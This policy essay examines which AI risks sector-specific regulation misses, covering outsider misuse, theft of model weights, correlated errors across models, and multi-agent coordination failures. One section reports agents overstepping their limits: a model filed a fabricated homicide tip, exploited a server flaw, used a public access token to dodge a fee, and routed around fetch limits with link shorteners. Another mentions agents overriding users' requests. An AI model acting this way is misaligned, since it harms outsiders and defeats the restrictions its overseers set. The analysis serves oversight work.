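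The rule is fair to a developer that sincerely bans a use. A company that built a chatbot for writing adverts shouldn't have to prepare documents for exam boards because one school ignored its terms. The rule is less fair if the developer knows that thousands of schools mark exams with its product and does nothing to stop them. Advertising counts towards the intended purpose, so a company that promoted its chatbot to examiners would struggle to rely on a ban in its terms. The case is harder when a company doesn't promote the banned use but knowingly profits from it.

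Developers of general-purpose models still have separate duties, whatever their terms of service forbid, but those duties call for less detailed documentation than is required for high-risk systems.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Legislators postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products, mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. Until then, a European school that uses a chatbot to mark exams must follow data protection and education law, but not the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

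### Which gaps regulators chose, and which they could close

Some of these gaps are deliberate. The US banking agencies chose to leave out generative AI and explained why. EU legislators did the same when they postponed the high-risk rules. Other gaps arose because the people who wrote the rules did not have such a product in mind. Congress defined medical devices by intended use long before one piece of software could answer both medical questions and unrelated ones. The 2011 guidance for banks left out generative AI because it did not yet exist in a form that banks could use.

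A deliberate deferral is easier to hold someone to, especially if it has an end date. The EU's has one, although legislators have already moved it once. The banking agencies set no date for revisiting the subject and promised only the request for information as a next step. If "novel and rapidly evolving" is the whole test, the exclusion could last as long as AI keeps improving. It would be better to name a review date, or an event such as banks using agents to approve loans, that would require the agencies to reconsider the exclusion.

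| Gap | How it arose | What the regulator could do alone | What it would need others for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI outside US guidance on banks' models | Deliberate deferral with no end date | Set minimum expectations for banks, using the OCC's framework as a start | Duties on developers that sell to every sector |
| General chatbots that give medical advice | Mostly the age of the legal definition; the relaxed enforcement in 2026 was deliberate | Clarify what counts as a medical purpose, and tighten enforcement | A new definition from Congress |
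| Federal staff who drift into high-impact uses | Probably an oversight | OMB could require checks on how staff use general assistants | Records from suppliers, through contracts |
| EU developers that exclude high-risk uses in their terms | A deliberate choice by legislators | The Commission could explain when a ban in the terms is too weak to count | An amendment to the Act |

Bank regulators may have the best chance of reaching developers directly. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal banking agencies examine companies that perform certain services for banks. It could plausibly cover a company that runs a lending chatbot for a bank, but it is much less clear that it covers the developer of the underlying model. Even if it did, the agencies would be examining the service to banks, not what the same model tells patients or pupils.

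Sector rules offer the least protection to the American school in the example. No federal agency approves teaching software before companies sell it, and federal privacy laws protect pupils' data but set no standard for what a tutor tells them. If the AI tutor teaches a class the wrong chemistry for a term, there is no sector regulator that could respond by updating its guidance.

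## Which risks fit no single sector's profile

Better sector rules would close some gaps but leave others open. For example, a regulator for teaching software could respond to an AI tutor that taught incorrect chemistry. It could do little if someone stole a copy of the model behind the tutor and used it for fraud, because the thief would be outside the education sector and the victims might be too.

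Four questions help to tell these gaps apart. They are a rough test and do not come from NIST or any regulator:

1. Does the harm fall within the sector?
2. Can a deployer in that sector detect it?
3. Can that deployer reduce it?
4. Does that deployer bear its cost?

A sector profile is most likely to work when the harm falls within the sector and the deployer can detect it and has to pay for it. The people who write the profile probably know about harms within their sector, and the sector's regulator can act on them. A deployer that can't detect a harm won't know when to respond, and one that doesn't pay for it has less reason to try. A profile may still work if one of these conditions isn't met. For example, a law can make a deployer pay for harm to other people, and a developer can supply records that the deployer lacks. But if most of the conditions aren't met, the main control probably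 belongs somewhere else.

### A risk that fits

Suppose the hospital's drug assistant recommends 50 milligrams of a drug instead of 5. Any harm falls on the hospital's own patient. A pharmacist who reviews unusual doses can catch the mistake before the patient gets the drug, and if the pharmacist misses it, the patient's symptoms or blood tests may reveal it. The hospital can set a maximum dose for each drug in its prescribing software, limit the assistant to its own drug list or stop using it. The patient suffers most, but the hospital pays for the longer stay and may face a lawsuit.

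Medication errors don't fit a health profile perfectly, because staff are less likely to notice a missing drug than a tenfold overdose, and a developer's update can cause the error. Still, a health profile could require dose limits and a pharmacist's review, and hospitals could apply both without the developer's help.

Five other risks do worse on the test:

| Risk | Within the sector? | Can a deployer detect it? | Can it reduce it? | Does it bear the cost? |
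|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug doses | Yes | Usually | Yes | Partly |
| Misuse by outsiders | Could be any sector | Only as a victim | Slightly | Only as a victim |
| Theft of model weights | No | No | Hardly at all | Rarely |
| Failures shared across sectors | Partly | Only its own failure | Partly | Only its own losses |
| Unintended actions that harm outsiders | Often not | Sometimes | Often | Rarely |
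| Many individually acceptable deployments | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely on its own | Partly |

### Misuse by outsiders

A sector profile is for organisations that use AI in that sector. A criminal with a chatbot subscription or a downloaded model has no reason to follow it.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases in which people misused its Claude models for cyber operations between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic assesses how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each operation. It considers AI-written attack code less dangerous than the help AI gives throughout an attack, which lets attackers hit more targets faster and with fewer resources. Bengio and colleagues also report that criminals and state-linked groups are using AI tools in cyberattacks, and they too rely on analyses by AI companies. These companies can count only the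 misuse they notice, so nobody knows how common misuse is.

A hospital may detect an intrusion, but it usually can't tell whether the attacker used an AI model, or which one. It can install updates, train staff and keep backups, and NIST's draft cybersecurity profile for AI covers such defences. They are worth having, but they may not keep up with the number of attacks.

Take an imaginary gang that attacks 20 organisations a month and gets into 2% of them. That is about five break-ins a year. With AI, the gang attacks 400 a month. Even if better defences halve its success rate to 1%, it now breaks into 48 organisations a year:

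- without AI: 20 × 0.02 × 12 = 4.8
- with AI and better defences: 400 × 0.01 × 12 = 48

A company that hosts the model could protect all the targets at once by closing the gang's account. This wouldn't work if the gang ran a downloaded model on its own computers, because it wouldn't need an account.

Biological misuse fits a sector profile even less well. An engineered disease would spread across every sector and probably across borders. Hospitals would be among the first to notice, but only once people were ill. Tighter controls on a hospital's own AI tools would not make the attack less likely, since the attacker would use something else.

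Some misuse goes through a regulated deployer. For example, a laboratory employee might ask the employer's AI assistant dangerous questions, and the employer could then review the records and suspend the account. A profile for laboratories could reasonably require employers to do this, but it would not cover someone using a personal account at home.

### Theft of model weights

If someone steals a copy of a model's weights, a hospital's drug assistant built on that model works as it did before, and the hospital may never hear of the theft. The thief has a copy without the safeguards the developer runs outside the model, and can train it further to remove its refusals.

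A hospital can't detect the theft of a model's weights from the developer's servers. It could choose a developer with a better reputation for security, but that wouldn't protect anyone from thefts from other developers. The main exception is an organisation that runs a licensed copy of a closed model on its own machines, because thieves could steal the weights from those machines.

Recovering from the theft of a model's weights is also harder than recovering from most security failures. Microsoft could revoke the stolen key in the Exchange Online intrusion, but a developer cannot revoke a copy of its weights. Prevention is therefore much more important, and only a developer can do most of it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tightened security around the model's weights as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model was dangerous enough to need this. A hospital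 that wanted help with discharge letters would have had no reason to ask for this.

Developers don't bear the full cost of a theft either. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business and cost everyone else $10 billion. A security measure that costs $50 million a year lowers the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points:

- benefit to the developer: 0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million a year
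- benefit to everyone, including the developer: 0.02 × $11 billion = $220 million a year

A developer that counted only its own losses would reject the measure, although it is worth more than four times its cost. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why it makes sense for a law to require developers to protect the weights, as the EU's AI Act does for models with systemic risk. Once a developer has published a model's weights, there is nothing left to steal and anyone can misuse the model.

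### Failures shared across sectors

Hospitals, banks, schools, power companies and railways might all depend on products built on the same model. Suppose each of these five sectors has a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five sectors fail in the same year is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000000001

If a general-purpose model has a 1% chance of failing in each of five sectors, and the failures are independent, the chance that it fails in all five is one in ten billion. If every failure comes from a fault in the shared model, the chance is 1%, a hundred million times higher. Each sector's profile would correctly list a 1% risk in either case.

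Most real cases would lie somewhere between the two, because some failures come from the model and others from local mistakes. Even a small shared part makes a large difference:

| | All failures independent | A tenth of each sector's risk comes from the shared model | All of it comes from the shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given sector fails | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that at least one sector fails | 4.9% | 4.5% | 1% |
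| Chance that all five fail | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The average number of failures is 0.05 a year in every column, and a year without any failure is more likely when the sectors share a model. Sharing is worse only if five simultaneous failures do more than five times the harm of one, which seems likely for these sectors. A hospital can run on generators during a power cut, but this gets much harder if the railways can't deliver fuel and the banks can't process payments.

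The hospital can see its own failure and prepare for it, for instance by keeping paper drug charts, but it can't easily find out which model the power company uses. When it picks the most popular model, it also adds slightly to a risk that everybody shares, and its own accounts don't reflect this.

Sectors could buy from different developers. This would help with an outage or a bad update at one company, but it would help less if the models make the same mistakes anyway. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

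| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard, from Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

In a third test, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, across 1,800 pairings. The researchers rated 450 of the pairings themselves and compared how far each model's ratings differed from theirs. Models tended to overrate or underrate the same applicants. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly.

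Choosing models from different companies removed little of the overlap in errors. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies, but only by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on Hugging Face. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they had data, design and size. A hospital and a bank that each chose the best model available might therefore end up with much the same weaknesses.

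The 60% figure should not be used in the calculation for the five sectors because it covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't give the chance that a second model fails when the first one does. Some of the agreement may also come from tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer will appear to share an error, and this would happen more often with accurate models. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The results are good evidence that changing suppliers does not make failures independent, but they don't establish how much protection the change gives.

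Shared errors also matter for a hospital that uses a second model to check the first. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, each grader overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The hospital should test the two models together on cases with known answers and keep the pharmacist's check.

### Unintended actions that harm outsiders

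An agent can also harm people who have no connection with the organisation that runs it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action that its models took:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction on data that required an access token or a fee
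- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States.

In the best-known case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's account, reports that the company had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

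Anthropic therefore had a control for this kind of harm, but the list of forbidden actions was missing one action. A hospital that wrote a similar list for its own agent could easily make the same mistake, and nothing in its security plan would look wrong.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. During those 72 days, the police could not tell that an AI agent had written the message they held, and Anthropic had not looked at its transcript. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

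The case does badly on two of the four questions. The harm fell outside the organisation that ran the agent, as would most of the burden if detectives had followed up the tip. A profile for police forces would not have helped, because it would cover the AI that police use, not the AI that writes to them.

Deployers may benefit from some of these actions. During a research project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee, so the researcher got the data and the agency lost the fee. Anthropic describes most of the cases as "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. A busy employee who sees only the finished task would think the model had done good work.

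Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company's report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they happened. A rate therefore can't be calculated from it. Other cases were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company found all four in its own transcripts. In a UK government test with the cyber safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

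Deployers can do more about unintended actions than about stolen weights. The hospital can limit an agent that fills in insurers' web forms to a short list of approved websites and have a person approve each submission. An approved list is safer than a list of forbidden actions because a forgotten item blocks a harmless task instead of allowing a harmful one. Anthropic took a blunter step and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. Its new tools blocked every case in the report. That is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because Anthropic already knew what to look for.

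A health profile could require the approved list. It could also require each agent to identify itself and give a contact address when writing to outsiders. With that information, the police could have complained in July.

### Harm from many acceptable deployments

One false tip to the police is a nuisance, but if 1,000 organisations each ran a test that sent one a year, the police would get nearly three a day. Each organisation could still truthfully report a single minor incident.

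Harm can also build up when no agent makes an obvious mistake. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving a whole group of users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. It tested up to five models on 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. In every setting, the users wanted more than the shared resource could provide, so someone had to prioritize or compromise.

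One setting was a clinic with a full calendar. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move a routine appointment and then find that patient another time. The researchers counted a success only if the urgent patient had an appointment before the deadline and the other patient had a new one. In two other settings, researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs, and programmers shared a queue for adding their work to a software release. The results below are for Claude Opus 5, with the separate agents able to message one another:

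| Setting | Measure | One shared agent | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Clinic, with facts about each patient spread over several calls | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% |
| Software release | Value of work included, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |

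In the fourth setting, groups shared a food order or a trip booking, and one user asked for something particular, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed for different reasons. With the research budget, many agents did nothing. The share of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% in groups of four to 25% in groups of sixteen. In the clinic, Opus 5 often gave an urgent patient a later date to avoid moving a routine appointment. When the facts were scattered and Opus 5 missed the case, at least one agent had all the facts about the patient's urgency by the end 80% of the time. With the group orders, another agent almost always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had the message in front of it only about half to two-thirds of the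 time when it ordered.

Some of this behaviour was unacceptable even on its own. In the group orders, agents overrode somebody's request at least once in 65% to 77% of runs. Claude agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of runs, according to an AI judge that nobody had checked against human judgement. Paliskara and colleagues did not establish that either behaviour caused the worse results. Many of the other failures would be hard to find by testing one agent alone, because an action such as booking a patient for Thursday is reasonable unless that patient can't wait.

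Simple changes raised success rates substantially. In the clinic, the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the shared agent without these instructions. For the group orders, the researchers reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule.

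A clinic that supplies all the agents can make such changes by instructing them, but if patients bring agents from a dozen companies, the clinic can only put rules into its booking system, such as refusing a late appointment for a patient marked urgent. A health profile could require such rules, so this risk does partly fit a sector when one organisation owns the shared resource. Using a single agent for everyone is less attractive than the table suggests, because that agent would have to see all the patients' details, and one fault would affect every patient.

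Agents that are too similar create a related problem. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents saw the same record, and each agent chose which resource to request. A group could complete up to eight jobs, and groups using the model Sol averaged 6.00. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent in a group also got a different number, and fell to 5.12 when all nine got the same number. The overall share of requests for each resource hardly changed between these last two conditions, so the gain came from differences within each group. Giving agents different numbers doesn't work for every model, since Claude Haiku agents all made the same choice whatever number they saw.

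For some shared resources there is no owner to set the rules. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with up to 20 employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. If the employers had ranked people independently and at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview from any of the 20:

0.75^20 ≈ 0.003

When each employer picked a model at random from those in the study, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Some of these rejections were warranted, because every employer used the same job description and some applicants were a poor match for it. But an applicant whom the models underrate has far fewer second chances than there are employers. Each employer can defend its own choice of software, and none can see that the others have rejected the same person. Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier theoretical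 argument that shared rankings can benefit applicants on average, because those who do get offers have more of them to choose from. A recruitment profile could require each employer to test its own tool for bias and still miss applicants whom every employer rejects.

### Whether each sector can hold part of a risk

Supporters of sector profiles can reply that no sector has to address a whole risk by itself. If each sector controls the risk at the stage it handles, their combined controls may provide adequate protection. Two existing arrangements give some support to this argument.

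The first is the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Somebody who wanted to make a dangerous virus would probably need to order custom-made DNA from a specialist company. These companies can compare each order with the sequences of known threats and check that the customer is genuine. This screening works regardless of which AI model, if any, advised the customer. It also interferes less with ordinary research than a chatbot that refuses all questions about viruses.

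DNA companies can therefore detect and reduce part of a risk that begins with AI, although the developer's customers in other sectors can't. However, DNA companies have a weak financial incentive to screen orders. Screening takes staff time and can drive buyers to less careful companies, while the public would suffer the harm from a missed order. As a result, voluntary screening tends to be incomplete.

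An average catch rate understates the risk from DNA synthesis companies that don't screen their orders. Suppose nine companies out of ten screen, and each catches 95% of dangerous orders. A buyer who places a dangerous order with a random company would be caught about 86% of the time, but one who finds out which company doesn't screen can order there and never be caught. A 2024 White House framework tried to close this gap by tying federal research funding to buying from companies that screen, though this doesn't affect buyers without such funding. An executive order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the framework.

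AI can also weaken this screening. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them, and that updated software caught most. DNA companies need to hear about such weaknesses from people who understand the models, so even a good control in one sector depends partly on work outside it. Cyberattacks have no comparable bottleneck, although email providers, browser makers and banks can each block part of a fraud.

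Financial regulators have gone further with failures that many organisations share. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms. It works in steps:

1. Each firm keeps a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and reports it to its regulator.
2. European authorities combine the registers to see which suppliers many firms depend on and would struggle to replace.
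3. The authorities can designate such a supplier as critical and appoint a lead overseer for it.
4. The overseer can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes.
5. If the supplier doesn't cooperate with requests for information or inspections, the overseer can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

The supplier can decline a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national regulators can make financial firms suspend or stop using the service. Britain has a similar scheme, under which the Treasury designates critical suppliers and the financial regulators oversee them.

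DORA deals directly with the weakness in the five-sector calculation. A bank that assesses its own supplier may see only a 1% risk of failure, but an authority with everyone's registers can see that 200 other banks would fail on the same day. The authority can then question the supplier itself, which US guidance for banks leaves mostly to the banks. The first list of critical suppliers, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, though banks may reach their models through a listed cloud company.

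The scheme still covers only finance. Suppose five sectors have 1,000 organisations each, and each sector's regulator examines any supplier that at least 100 of them use. A developer with 80 customers in each sector would fall below every regulator's threshold, although 400 organisations depended on it. To find that developer, somebody would have to combine the registers of all five sectors. The registers would also have to identify the model underneath each product, since a hospital's contract may name only the software company.

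DORA also focuses on keeping services running securely. It is well suited to an outage at a developer, but less so to a model that stays online and turns down the same loan applicants at every bank. It does not protect an outsider who receives a false message from a bank's AI agent.

Theft of weights is the hardest risk to divide by sector, because a thief can cause harm without going through any ordinary sector. The closest equivalent to a DNA company is probably a business that rents out computing power, since a thief needs powerful machines to run a large model for many users. These businesses could check who their largest customers are and what they are running. That might stop a criminal gang, but a government that stole a model could run it in its own data centres.
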